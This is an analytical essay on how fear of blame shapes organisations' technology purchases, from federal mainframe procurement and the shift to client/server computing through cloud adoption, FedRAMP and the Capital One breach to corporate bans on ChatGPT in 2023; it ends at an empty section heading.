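The United States government kept inventories of the computers in each of its offices. Comparing one year's inventory with the next shows which office bought a new machine, who made it and what the office already owned. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, used these inventories to reconstruct federal purchases of mainframes, the large central computers of the period, from 1972 to 1983. Later researchers obtained records of thousands of company computer centres, or measured what happened to the reputation and pay of executives whose firms took up fashionable ideas. None of these researchers set out to study career risk, and their results bear on it only where fear of blame and ordinary business sense would have led buyers to do different things.

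### Why federal offices left IBM

In the private sector, IBM's customers were the most loyal in the industry. Surveys in the 1970s found that about 90% of IBM users who bought another mainframe stayed with IBM, compared with 60% to 80% for other makers. Among federal offices that owned mainframes from a single maker, however, only 56% of IBM's customers bought from the same maker again, compared with 84% of Honeywell's and 73% of Univac's.

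Many people in federal computing blamed politics. The Brooks Act of 1965 let the government's central purchasing agency supervise computer purchases. Its namesake, Texas congressman Jack Brooks, had a reputation for examining IBM orders more closely than others. Paul Werling's 1983 dissertation described it as common knowledge that Brooks's committee would delay an IBM order if it could. So for a federal official, IBM may have been the choice most likely to bring trouble, contrary to the old saying.

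Greenstein looked instead at the machines agencies already owned. Many had bought IBM's 1400 series in the early 1960s. IBM then brought out the System/360 and, later, the compatible System/370, but programs written for a 1400 did not carry over easily to either. IBM supplied software that let a 360 run 1400 programs, but government auditors considered this a poor long-term solution. An office with a 360 could move to a newer IBM machine and keep its programs, while an office with a 1400 faced a costly conversion whichever maker it chose.

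To separate the advantage of being the existing supplier from the advantage of compatibility, Greenstein used a multinomial logit, a standard model of choice among several options. It gives each vendor a score for each purchase and turns the scores into probabilities:

chance of choosing vendor j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all five vendors

The score depended on whether the office already owned one of the vendor's mainframes, how much it had invested, how new its machines were, and the type of office and system. Greenstein kept only offices whose existing mainframes, if any, came from a single maker, so the incumbent was clear. This left 559 purchases, or 613 when he included the machines of two makers that had quit the industry. He then added separate terms for owning any IBM mainframe and for owning a 360 or 370.

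His estimates for the 559 purchases imply the following effects when the office's newest machine is two and a half years old, about the sample average:

| What the office already owned | Effect on that maker's odds against any given rival |
|---|---|
| A mainframe from a maker other than IBM | multiplied by 11 |
| An IBM 360 or 370 | multiplied by 8 |
| Only an older, incompatible IBM mainframe | multiplied by 0.8 |

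Owning an IBM machine of the wrong generation gave IBM no advantage at an office's next purchase. The estimated effect of owning a 360 or 370 was more than six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. How much an office had invested with its supplier made little difference, which fits a one-time switching cost, such as retraining staff, better than one that grows with every machine. In the working paper, Greenstein thought that incompatibility and political bias had probably both hurt IBM. In the published version, Greenstein (1993) attributed the disadvantage largely to incompatibility.

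This counts against a simple reading of the IBM saying. Offices with a 1400 and offices with a 360 had both dealt with IBM's salesmen and engineers. If officials had wanted the comfort of a familiar and dominant name, both groups should have gone back to IBM.

The evidence is still consistent with a subtler form of blame avoidance. Federal procedures allowed an agency to add the estimated cost of converting its programs to any outside vendor's bid. If the incumbent bid $2 million and a rival bid $1.8 million, a conversion cost of $400,000 raised the rival's bid to $2.2 million. An official whose agency owned a 360 could show this calculation to a suspicious committee, but an official with a 1400 could not. Greenstein suggested that overseers may have concentrated on purchases where the agency had no conversion costs to cite. Compatibility therefore made IBM cheaper for the agency and easier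 for the official to defend.

He could not identify who chose each system, so he could not compare officials who had more to lose with those who had less. Offices that still ran 1400s in the 1970s may have differed from the rest in ways he did not measure, such as having been unhappy with IBM for years. His sample includes only offices that bought a system, so it provides no evidence on whether any office delayed buying.

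Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, studied when agencies buy from one chosen vendor without inviting rival bids, a decision that leaves an official more exposed. He found that the value of a purchase and the extent of competition among vendors had an important influence on whether agencies held a competition. An agency's long experience with its incumbent vendor, or its experience with IBM, also helped predict its choice. Both a careful agency and a nervous official would consider these factors. The agency would do so because a competition takes time and is worth holding only if it might attract a better offer, and the official because a large purchase without rival bids is hard to defend if the machine disappoints.

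### The slow retreat from the mainframe

By the late 1980s companies had an alternative to the mainframe in client/server computing, which divides the work between personal computers on people's desks (the clients) and networked machines that store data and process transactions (the servers). Technologists expected companies to switch fairly quickly. One popular theory was that the organisations with the most complicated systems would switch first, since they had the most to gain from computers that were easier to use.

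In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) followed 12,545 American computer centres that used mainframes in 1989, close to 60% of all such users. By the end of 1994, about 60% had installed new server-class machines, but only 15% had retired their last mainframe. A fifth of the centres dropped out of the survey before then, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

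Observers blamed the slow pace on two culprits. One was vendor lock-in, the idea that IBM and other makers had trapped their customers with software that ran only on their own machines. The other was the computing department, which supposedly obstructed a change that would make its skills obsolete. Bresnahan and Greenstein proposed a third explanation, co-invention, meaning the changes to work, software and organisation that a buyer must make before a new technology is of use. The survey asked computing managers about machines and programs, so each explanation had to be represented by a kind of software:

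| Explanation | What represented it in 1989 | Time to first server | Time to removal of last mainframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor lock-in | Share of bought software written by the mainframe's maker | Longer | No clear difference |
| Obstruction by the computing department | Share of important software written in-house | Longer, but only at complex centres | No clear difference |
| Co-invention | Database and communications tools, as opposed to scientific software | Longer | Longer, though less certainly |

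They estimated these effects with a duration model, which predicts how long each centre takes to reach a milestone and allows for centres that have not reached it by the time the records end.

The share of software written in-house serves as the measure of obstruction, because a department that writes its own programs knows things that nobody else in the firm knows and could use that knowledge to hold up a change. The share made no measurable difference where applications were simple, but where they were complex, an increase of 25 percentage points lengthened the expected wait for a first server by 10% to 15%. The same increase did not lengthen the time to the last mainframe's removal. Bresnahan and Greenstein reasoned that a department protecting itself would have kept resisting, whereas one with unusual programs to rewrite would have sped up once it had learned how.

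Similarly, centres locked in by close ties to their mainframe's maker started later but did not finish later. Using independent firms' software that worked on only one maker's machines was a better predictor of a late finish. Those firms often served small markets and could not afford to rewrite their products for the new machines.

The evidence fit the co-invention explanation better. Programs that simulate the weather or look for oil affect few people's jobs, and centres that ran many of them adopted servers first. A centre with a quarter of its software in scientific packages could expect a 13% shorter wait for its first server than one with basic system software instead. The gap in waiting time between scientific centres and those that had built their own complex systems was more than 25%. Chemical and oil companies were among the leaders. Banks, insurers and state and local governments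 trailed, because a bank that changes the system behind its cash machines also has to change how its branches and call centres work. Many of these late adopters had a great deal to gain. Tolbert and Zucker's account, in which the organisations with the greatest practical need adopt first, did not hold here, because those organisations also faced the highest costs.

This order of adoption also limited how much organisations could learn from each other. Bresnahan and Greenstein point out that experience spreads best when adopters resemble one another and those with the most to gain go first. A bank could learn little from an oil company's success with geological calculations.

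They reject the obstruction theory more firmly in the conclusion than in the results, where they say only that they "weakly prefer" the explanation based on unusual programs. Kenneth Flamm, an economist whose comments appeared with the paper, thought small computers had been replacing mainframes throughout the 1980s and that the central computer facility was "the last bastion of organized resistance," which is close to the obstruction theory. He also noted that they had no data on prices, and that nobody had checked whether communications software indicates a complex organisation. A centre that hired an outside firm to run its mainframe work would look in these records as if it had moved to servers.

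Career risk may be a valid explanation even if obstruction is not. The obstruction theory concerns specialists who protect the value of their skills and are better off if the new system never arrives. A manager who fears blame may want the new system but not want to be responsible for installing it. Bresnahan and Greenstein had no measure of that fear. None of their variables described the manager (years in the job, for example) or recorded what had happened to colleagues whose projects failed.

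Worse, their measure of co-invention probably also picks up exposure to blame. If a server fails during a geological calculation, the engineers can run it again overnight, but if an airline's reservation system fails, the airline stops selling seats and the newspapers report it. The software used to identify centres that are hard to reorganise also identifies centres where failure is public. Co-invention and exposure to blame therefore both predict that airlines and banks will wait.

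The late start and normal finish of centres with in-house software are just as ambiguous, because they could reflect either a department learning to rewrite its programs or a manager waiting for others to go first. Another result slightly favours co-invention. Among centres that had begun to install servers, the complex ones were no more likely than others to expand their mainframes. Managers looking for the most defensible purchase might have been expected to buy more of the familiar mainframes, although buying nothing is also easy to defend.

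Rasmusen's theory of caution without fear explains much of the same evidence. The centres that waited had working mainframe systems, and the value of a replacement was hard to judge in advance. David Brownstone, the other commentator, pointed out that the tools for building client/server systems were improving every year, so a firm that foresaw this had a good reason to wait.

### Did everyone copy Kodak?

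Some companies outsourced their computer centres. In 1989 Eastman Kodak, the photography company, hired IBM to run its data centres. Large, successful companies had usually kept such work in-house. Many other companies signed outsourcing contracts in the following years. Lawrence Loh and N. Venkatraman argued in 1992 that companies had adopted outsourcing mainly by imitating each other, and that imitation grew stronger after Kodak's contract. In 1997 Qing Hu, Carol Saunders and Mary Gebelt studied more firms over a longer period and concluded that a mixture of imitation and outside influences, such as the press and vendors' sales efforts, described the spread of outsourcing better than imitation alone.

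Both teams inferred the source of influence from the shape of the adoption curve. In general form, the model is

new adopters in a period = (a + b × firms that have adopted) × firms that have not

where *a* stands for outside influence and *b* for imitation. Take 100 firms. With imitation alone and *b* at 0.005, about one firm adopts in the first period if two have done so already, between 12 and 13 adopt when half have done so, and between four and five adopt when 90 have. With outside influence alone and *a* at 0.1, the corresponding numbers are about ten, five and one. A slow start followed by a surge therefore favours imitation, and a fast start that fades favours outside influence.

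But a surge can also occur without imitation. Suppose the same 100 firms differ in how far the price of outsourcing must fall before it is worthwhile for them, with most firms near the middle of the range, and the price falls steadily. Few firms sign at first, many in the middle and few at the end, even if no firm knows what the others are doing. The disagreement over Kodak is therefore about which curve fits best, and neither answer would show why any one company signed.

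Companies may also imitate one another for reasons other than fear. A finance chief may sign an outsourcing contract because she learned from Kodak's roughly what outsourcing costs, or because her board can hardly criticise her for doing what Kodak did. The date of her contract would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which reason she had. Companies that copied Kodak to learn should have copied it less once the results of the early contracts became public, so it would be more informative to know whether copying declined then.

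### What following fashion pays

Executives' reputations and pay bear more directly on career risk than lists of machines do. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies in the first half of the 1990s. They counted the press articles linking each company with three management ideas then in fashion: work teams, employee empowerment and total quality management, a company-wide effort to improve products and processes. They adjusted the count for the company's size or its total press coverage. To identify the companies that had seriously put total quality management into practice, they relied on two other researchers' work based on interviews with managers, which found 36 among the 100.

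Neither publicity about total quality management nor putting it into practice had any detectable effect on changes in profitability over three to five years, but companies that adopted it improved their reputations. *Fortune* magazine's annual survey asks executives, outside directors and financial analysts to rate companies in industries they know. Between 1991 and 1995, adopters gained about 0.35 points, against an average score of 6.7, relative to companies with the same size, profits and earlier reputation. Publicity raised reputation further, whether or not a company had put the programme into practice.

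This is some of the most direct evidence for Meyer and Rowan's claim that organisations gain acceptance through appearances. Raters gave these companies higher marks for innovation and management quality, but not for financial soundness or use of assets, which they could check against the accounts. Financial analysts were as impressed as executives in the same industry.

Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose with publicity about the fashionable ideas, and total quality management had a similar effect over time. Their long-term pay, such as stock options, did not rise. Staw and Epstein suggest this may be because boards tie long-term pay to performance, which leaves less room for rewarding a modern image. Most CIOs in Dataiku's survey now expect their own pay to be tied to measured results. If Staw and Epstein are right, tying pay to results in this way should weaken the reward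 for following fashion.

These are correlations, though the comparisons over time make them more convincing. An energetic chief executive might attract the press, start new programmes and negotiate a better salary, even if the board did not care about the programmes. A whole corporation's profits are also an imprecise measure of what teams do in a few factories. Staw and Epstein acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether executives pursued these rewards or received them by luck.

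Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, asked the same questions about technology. He studied 109 companies from the *Fortune* 500 lists of 1994 to 2003 that had reported their planned spending on eight innovations. These were e-commerce, data warehouses, groupware for sharing work, software rented from an outside provider, customer relationship management, enterprise resource planning (software that links a firm's main operations), knowledge management and business process reengineering.

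Companies that the press mentioned more often alongside a technology gaining popularity had better reputations the following year, even if they had not invested in the technology. A 1% increase in such mentions was associated with a 0.52% higher reputation score and about 0.27% more pay for the chief executive. Technologies past their peak in the press brought no gain in reputation.

Actual investment was associated with larger rewards. For each $1 million a company put into fashionable technologies, Wang reports a rise of 0.66 points in its reputation the next year, on a scale of 1 to 10, and about $45,000 more in pay for its chief executive. The reputation figure cannot hold for large sums. At that rate, $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top, and companies of this size spend far more on computing, so the direction of these results is more believable than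 their size.

Companies that the press merely associated with a technology were no more or less profitable afterwards, but those that invested more than their peers were less profitable in the next year and more profitable by the third. Co-invention would produce this pattern, because staff must learn the new system and reorganise their work around it before the gains come. The companies that Staw and Epstein studied saw no such recovery from total quality management, even after several years. Wang's explanation is that most of the technologies became part of daily work after the excitement passed, whereas many companies dropped management fashions such as quality circles and kept little of value from them.

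An executive's reputation and pay rise in the year after the investment, when profits are down. An executive who leaves after two years gets the higher salary without having to show the third-year results. One who arrives in the second year may get credit for a recovery that resulted from a predecessor's investment.

A payment for investing, whatever the outcome, would also change the worked example of the insurer's agent. If the manager received $45,000 for going ahead, the good project would be worth $22,000 personally to a manager who would fail alone, instead of −$23,000, and the manager would accept it rather than refuse. But the bad project, which loses the firm $0.5 million on average, would be worth $34,000 to a manager whose peers had also bought, even if the board did not punish refusal. Wang's figure is an average for chief executives across companies, so it is weak evidence of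 what a procurement manager or a CIO would receive. The example shows only that a reward of this size, if boards really pay it, could overcome caution about both good and bad projects.

### Delay, distorted choice and haste

Delay is the best documented of the three effects. *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994), an earlier study of the years up to 1991, found that very few buyers had chosen client/server systems, but many had cut back on mainframes while they waited for the new technology to mature. Mainframe sales fell well before client/server sales took off.

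The same paper roughly estimates what they were afraid of losing. Programming by staff and consultants, which a firm can't resell, made up at most about a third of a project's cost, yet computer centres behaved as if about four fifths of the cost was unrecoverable. Bresnahan and Greenstein based this on earlier work with Harumi Ito, which found that demand had to fall about four times as far for a centre to cut capacity as it had to rise for the centre to expand. They attributed most of the difference to the cost of changing business practices. A manager who would be embarrassed to scrap a system he had championed would behave in the same way, so part of the four fifths may reflect the risk to managers' reputations.

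It is uncertain whether waiting made the switch easier. Many centres that change systems run the old and new ones side by side for a time, which is expensive but lets them go back if the new one fails. Bresnahan and Greenstein called a switch hard if a centre's mainframe capacity fell only in the year after its server capacity rose, and easy if both happened in the same year. Using a model that adjusts for the type of centre, they concluded that hard switches became less common relative to easy ones. In their unadjusted counts, however, hard switches rose from 24% of the total in 1988–90 to 50% in 1992–94. Perhaps the centres with the most difficult systems moved last. If so, a centre that waited may have had an easier switch than it would have had earlier, even though the average switch had become harder.

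The evidence on distorted choice comes mainly from federal offices, where IBM's name gave it no advantage without compatible machines. This may not hold for companies, because Jack Brooks watched federal orders but not theirs. IBM's 90% loyalty among private customers could have come from compatibility, good service or nervous managers. Repeating Greenstein's comparison on private buyers would help, since a company with an incompatible IBM machine had to convert its programs whichever supplier it chose. If such companies still returned to IBM far more often than new customers chose it, conversion costs could not be the reason.

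The studies of fashion show that companies had a motive to buy too early, but they don't clearly show that doing so caused harm. The companies in Wang's study that invested in fashionable technology did worse in the first year but better by the third, so boards that rewarded these investments may have encouraged purchases that were good for the firm. Proving haste would require comparing these companies with similar ones that bought the same technology two years later, when it was cheaper and better understood. If the late buyers made the same gains without the bad first year, the early ones bought too soon. Companies that bought early to learn would be an exception, because some of their losses would come from working out things that the late buyers could learn from others.

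## 2006 to 2024: how cloud computing became the safe choice

Companies that had kept their mainframes through the early 1990s faced a similar decision after 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet. Microsoft and Google later did the same. Customers of these cloud computing services run their programs in the provider's data centres and pay for what they use instead of buying servers. In the public cloud, many customers share the provider's machines. Banks mostly preferred private clouds, which use similar software on machines reserved for one organisation. By 2023, according to Forrester's *The New Major Cloud Adopters*, major banks and insurers all relied heavily on the public cloud. By then the service had improved and managers had better ways to defend buying it, so it is hard to tell which change persuaded them.

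### Using the cloud without saying so

The early refusals had reasonable business grounds. In 2014 Bank of America's chief technology officer, David Reilly, said the bank had compared public cloud prices with its own costs and saw "no economic reason" to move. Forrester's *A Short History Of Financial Services In The Cloud* reports that most of the industry agreed. A bank that has already paid for its data centres saves little by no longer using them, and moving old programs requires the kind of co-invention that had slowed the move away from mainframes. Many banks also feared that sharing machines with other cloud customers would weaken their security.

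In 2015 Capital One, a large American bank, broke with its peers by announcing that it would move entirely to Amazon's cloud, including its existing applications. It argued that they would be more secure there than in the bank's own data centres.

Other banks were using the cloud more than they admitted. Fortune (2016) spoke on background to a few more "too big to fail" American banks, all of which were running applications on Amazon's cloud. This is the reverse of adoption in name only, since they used the technology but kept quiet about it. They may have had other reasons for silence, such as not wanting to tell attackers where their systems were. Still, a cautious manager elsewhere looking for a precedent would have found little besides Capital One.

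Official surveys are a better guide to timing. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms whether they pay for cloud services:

| Year | Share of EU firms paying for cloud services |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 18% |
| 2016 | 19% |
| 2020 | 36% |
| 2021 | 42% |
| 2023 | 45% |
| 2025 | 53% |

The figures for 2014 and 2025 are from EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* (2026), those for 2016, 2020 and 2021 from Greek City Times, and the one for 2023 from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The share of EU enterprises using paid cloud services barely changed between 2014 and 2016, then almost doubled by 2020. As with outsourcing after Kodak's contract, this pattern could reflect either imitation or falling prices and better products. Eurostat counts a small firm that rents its email the same as a bank that has closed its data centres, so the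 figures don't show how much of their work firms moved to the cloud.

### Auditors, regulators and the CIA

Independent audit reports were one of the first defences buyers had. A cloud provider hires an outside firm to test whether its security controls exist and work, then shows customers the report. The audits probably made the services safer, because the provider had to write its controls down and fix any gaps before the auditor returned. But the provider chooses and pays the auditor, and the report covers only the provider's side. Customers still set their own permissions and firewalls, and a bank's board cannot learn from an audit of Amazon whether the bank has set them properly.

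In 2011, the United States government told agencies to prefer cloud services where these were secure and cost-effective, and created its own approval scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Until then, each agency had vetted each service separately. Under FedRAMP, an outside firm assesses a service against common standards, FedRAMP's staff review the result, and any agency can reuse the approval. An official who buys an authorised service can show that specialists approved it.

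The number of FedRAMP authorisations at 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, according to *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that authorisations rose by another 60% between 2019 and 2023. Yet many officials were willing to buy without this protection. In the 2019 audit, 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP, and one was using 90 services outside it.

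FedRAMP can make a service safer if its reviewers find flaws and the provider fixes them. Safety also depends on agencies continuing to check the provider's security reports after approval, as they are supposed to. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that agencies had fully carried out this monitoring for only three of the systems. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, and understaffed agencies might neglect monitoring whatever their motives. But an official who mainly wanted protection from blame could stop once the service was authorised, even though keeping hackers out also requires monitoring.

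Banks also worried that regulators might forbid the move to the cloud, and regulators addressed that worry. In 2012 American regulators told banks that they regarded cloud computing as another form of outsourcing. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said it saw no fundamental reason why firms could not use the cloud within its rules. Banks remained responsible for the work they outsourced, so they had reason to be careful. Once issued, such guidance makes a purchase easier to defend, but it makes the purchase safer only if banks follow the guidance and examiners check that they do.

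In 2013 the CIA set an easily cited precedent by giving Amazon a four-year, $600 million contract to build a cloud for the American intelligence agencies. Amazon's bid came to $148 million in the CIA's price comparison, according to Nextgov's *Inside the IBM/Amazon protest* (2013). IBM, the supplier that supposedly got nobody fired, bid about $54 million less, as *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013) reported, but the CIA preferred Amazon's "superior technical solution."

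CIA officials soon had to defend their choice of Amazon. IBM protested, and GAO upheld the complaint in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). Whytsell (2013) explains in *Award Remains Cloudy* that the CIA had not compared the prices on an equal basis and had relaxed security terms in negotiations with Amazon. GAO recommended reopening the competition. Amazon sued, and in October the U.S. Court of Federal Claims held in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013) that reopening was unnecessary because IBM had no chance of winning.

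After the CIA hired Amazon to build it a cloud, a bank's technology chief could tell the board that even the CIA trusted Amazon. This made the public cloud easier to defend, but the contract was weak evidence of its security. A bank would rent machines shared with other customers, while Amazon was to install the CIA's cloud inside the agency's own data centres. Amazon's executives had argued that private clouds of this kind were not real cloud computing.

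### Who paid for the Capital One breach

In July 2019 Capital One disclosed that an intruder had obtained personal data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. She was a former Amazon employee who had got in through a misconfigured firewall, a weakness that the bank and Amazon both said was not specific to the cloud. *After the Capital One Breach, Should Big Business Fear the Public Cloud?* (Hackett, 2019) quotes a security manager at Cloudflare who partly disagreed. He thought Amazon's setup had made the breach much worse because it was too easy to trick a server into connecting where it shouldn't. That November, Amazon released a new version of the feature involved, which added protection against this trick. Banks that had waited to move to the cloud could now rent a somewhat safer service than the one Capital One had moved to.

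That doesn't prove that waiting was the right choice. Ed Amoroso, a former security chief of AT&T, told Hackett that the alternative to the cloud was a company's own data centre, which was not perfect either. A bank that stayed out of the cloud avoided this weakness but kept whatever weaknesses its own systems had.

JD Supra puts the cost of compensation and fines at more than $270 million, about 1% of the bank's 2019 revenue. This included an $80 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that around 2015 the bank had failed to set up effective ways to assess risk before moving to the cloud. It also found that the bank's internal auditors had then missed numerous weaknesses, and that its board had not acted effectively to hold management accountable for some of the concerns the auditors did raise.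 The regulator punished the bank for moving carelessly and did not object to the cloud itself. But the penalty came about five years after the failure it addressed, so the regulator's guidance had done little to make the move safer at the time.

The bank's security chief, Michael Johnson, lost his post and became an adviser in November 2019, Banking Dive reported. At least a dozen experienced security employees left the bank. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by American Banker, many were frustrated because they had told Johnson and other executives about security lapses and believed that nobody had fully dealt with the problems.

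The chief executive, Richard Fairbank, did better. Capital One's *Proxy Statement* (2020) shows that the board awarded him $19.75 million for 2019, the year of the breach. His target for that year and his award for 2018 were both $17.5 million. The board said it had considered the damage from the breach, but it also credited him with a swift and open response and with a year in which shareholders earned a 39% return. It might have awarded him more without the breach. About two thirds of the award was in shares whose final number depended on the bank's results over the next three years, so he may have ended up with more or less than the stated amount.

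None of this was punishment for choosing Amazon. Weeks after the disclosure, the finance chief told investors that the bank was still "all in" on the cloud, according to CFO Dive. By December 2020 the bank had closed its last data centres. Executives could still be blamed for running the cloud badly, but the decision to use it seems to have needed little defence.

Other banks do not appear to have slowed down for long. Four months after the disclosure, AFME (2019), a trade body for investment banks in Europe, published 14 recommendations supporting continued public cloud adoption. American Banker later reported that American banks had increased their cloud use and that momentum grew from early 2021, by which time Capital One had completed its move. These reports can't rule out a pause of several months in late 2019. The pandemic also makes the comparison harder, because it gave banks a separate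 reason to want systems their staff could use from home.

There are two possible explanations for why banks kept moving to the cloud after the breach. Careful banks could have studied it and found that better controls would have prevented it. Managers who wanted to avoid blame could have continued because so many other banks were already moving that one failure no longer made the choice look reckless. A breach in 2015, when Capital One was almost alone, would have been a better test, because if blame were the main concern, other banks should have stopped even if the cause was just as easy to fix.

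The banks that had waited to move to the cloud were right about some of the risks. According to Finextra, the US Treasury reported in 2023 that cloud providers needed to give banks more information and that the supply of people with cloud skills was "well below demand." A bank that could not hire enough of these people in 2015 had a good reason to delay, whether or not its managers also feared for their careers.

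### Authorised because agencies already used it

Despite reviewers' doubts, FedRAMP approved GCC High, a version of Microsoft's email, document and meeting software for sensitive government data. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the case from internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High and began using it in early 2020, after its own review and one by an outside firm. FedRAMP started its review that April, and its rules let agencies use the product in the meantime. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft provided only part of what they wanted and complained that no standard existed for the diagrams. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and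 Kratos, two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers broke into the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorised. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, understood that his office would be blamed politically if hackers broke into any service it had approved. That October, he ended the review of GCC High, a more expensive version, after 480 hours and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

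Melinda Rogers, the Justice official who had approved GCC High, had the opposite incentive. She had won praise for modernising the department's systems, but without FedRAMP's approval she would have been "left holding the bag" after a serious hack, as ProPublica put it. She sided with Microsoft and kept pressing for authorisation. Her department also had ordinary reasons to want it, since abandoning a widely used system would have been expensive and the department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres.

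FedRAMP restarted the review in 2024 under a new director, Pete Waterman. The new team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing its overall security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because refusal would have affected agencies that already used it. A cover report warned agencies that the product carried unknown risks.

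By then, refusing approval may have been the worse option for the government. The more serious mistake was letting agencies depend on GCC High before the review was finished, because FedRAMP could then hardly refuse it. Other agencies had treated Justice's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards, and FedRAMP then treated their use of it as a reason to approve it. As in the model of reputational herding, the large number of users added little evidence beyond the first evaluation.

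The approval did not make the product safer, though it came with conditions for further oversight, which Microsoft says it has met. Even after the approval, Justice officials did not learn until 2025, from ProPublica, that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain its cloud systems, although the department barred foreigners from such work. Microsoft says it told Justice about its foreign engineers before 2020, and it has since stopped using engineers in China on government systems.

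Microsoft rejects the wider criticism. In the post *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the executive in charge of Office 365, calls the reporting flawed and the review comprehensive, and says that authorisations normally include a list of problems still to fix. Lorimer does not address how much agencies' existing use influenced the decision.

FedRAMP has since become stricter in some respects. In July 2026 Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to federal agencies, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). That month FedRAMP (2026) also told providers that had not answered its security emails to submit a plan by 4 August or lose their certification. FedRAMP can carry out such a threat much more easily when few agencies rely on the service.

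### When everyone's supplier fails

Once a product is the safe choice for each buyer, a single fault can disrupt many buyers at once. Banks told the Treasury they feared this from cloud providers, but the best example so far is the faulty update of 19 July 2024 to CrowdStrike's software, which monitors computers for intruders. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, yet technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

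Individual buyers have little reason to prevent this. Suppose ten airlines can choose among ten security products, each of which fails on one day in 1,000, so that an airline loses the same amount of time whichever it picks. If every airline picks a different product, one of them is out of action on about ten days in 1,000, and its passengers can usually rebook with the other nine. If they all pick the same product, they all stop on the same one day in 1,000, and passengers have no other airline to rebook with.

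The extra harm falls on passengers, so even an airline run by its owner might ignore it. Career risk makes the problem worse, because a hired manager would rather fail when everyone else does. But many firms may have chosen CrowdStrike because they thought it was the best at catching intruders, and a less popular product might have let more of them in. Its wide use is therefore not evidence that managers were afraid for their careers.

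Choosing a popular supplier protects a manager only if the supplier's failures hurt competitors equally. After a CrowdStrike update, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while other large American airlines hit by the same update recovered sooner. When Delta blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft, both companies asked why its competitors had recovered faster.

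## 2022 to 2026: from banning AI tools to being blamed for not using them

Cloud computing entered companies through their technology departments, whereas employees began using ChatGPT in their web browsers after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. Anyone could paste in a contract or a page of code and ask for help, and many did so before their employers had decided whether to allow it. Managers therefore had to make that decision before anyone proposed buying AI tools, and in early 2023 many banned them.

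### The bans of 2023

JPMorgan Chase restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and several other banks imposed similar restrictions around the same time. According to press reports, JPMorgan was applying its usual controls on outside software rather than responding to a particular incident. The telecoms company Verizon blocked the chatbot on its corporate systems because it feared losing control of customer information and source code. Apple, which was developing its own AI, restricted it in May.

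Samsung's semiconductor division let engineers use ChatGPT, and within weeks some of them had pasted in confidential source code. In a memo that Bloomberg reported in May 2023, Samsung banned such tools on company devices and internal networks. It said that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users. Employees who broke the rules could lose their jobs.

These worries were reasonable. OpenAI could use conversations with the consumer chatbot to train later models, and in March 2023 a bug briefly showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. A company run by its owner might have banned ChatGPT too, but a hired manager had a further reason to do so. When a leak happens at a company with no rule, its managers are at fault for failing to set one. A ban shifts the blame to the employee who broke it, which protects the manager who issued it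 even if few people obey.

The case for a complete ban weakened in August 2023, when OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. A year later, JPMorgan had given its own AI assistant to more than 60,000 employees. The bank may have spent that year preparing carefully, or it may have been waiting to see what others did.

### Unofficial use

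Many employees used AI tools that their employers had not approved or paid for. The best-known figures on this come from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, a project on AI agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 40% of the companies it covered had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% of the companies covered regularly used personal AI tools for work. The second figure counts companies, so a company with 10,000 employees could be included because of a handful of them. People often misquote it as the share of workers who used these tools.

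NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Conference attendees are probably more interested in AI than most people. If the 40% figure comes from the 52 organisations, its margin of error is about 13 points either way. Using a personal account also isn't always against the rules, since an employer with no subscription may not mind. The figures support the claim that unofficial use was common among companies of this kind, but they don't show how much work employees did with it.

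Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025) found that 94% of chief executives suspected their employees were using generative AI without approval. A year later, 54% of the CIOs Dataiku surveyed said they had found such use. A chief executive who suspects that employees are ignoring a ban may be better off personally leaving it in place than lifting it, because the work gets done faster and any leak is still the employee's fault. But the company is worse off than if it had approved a tool, because it cannot learn which uses save time or see what data leaves the company.

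### Orders and usage targets

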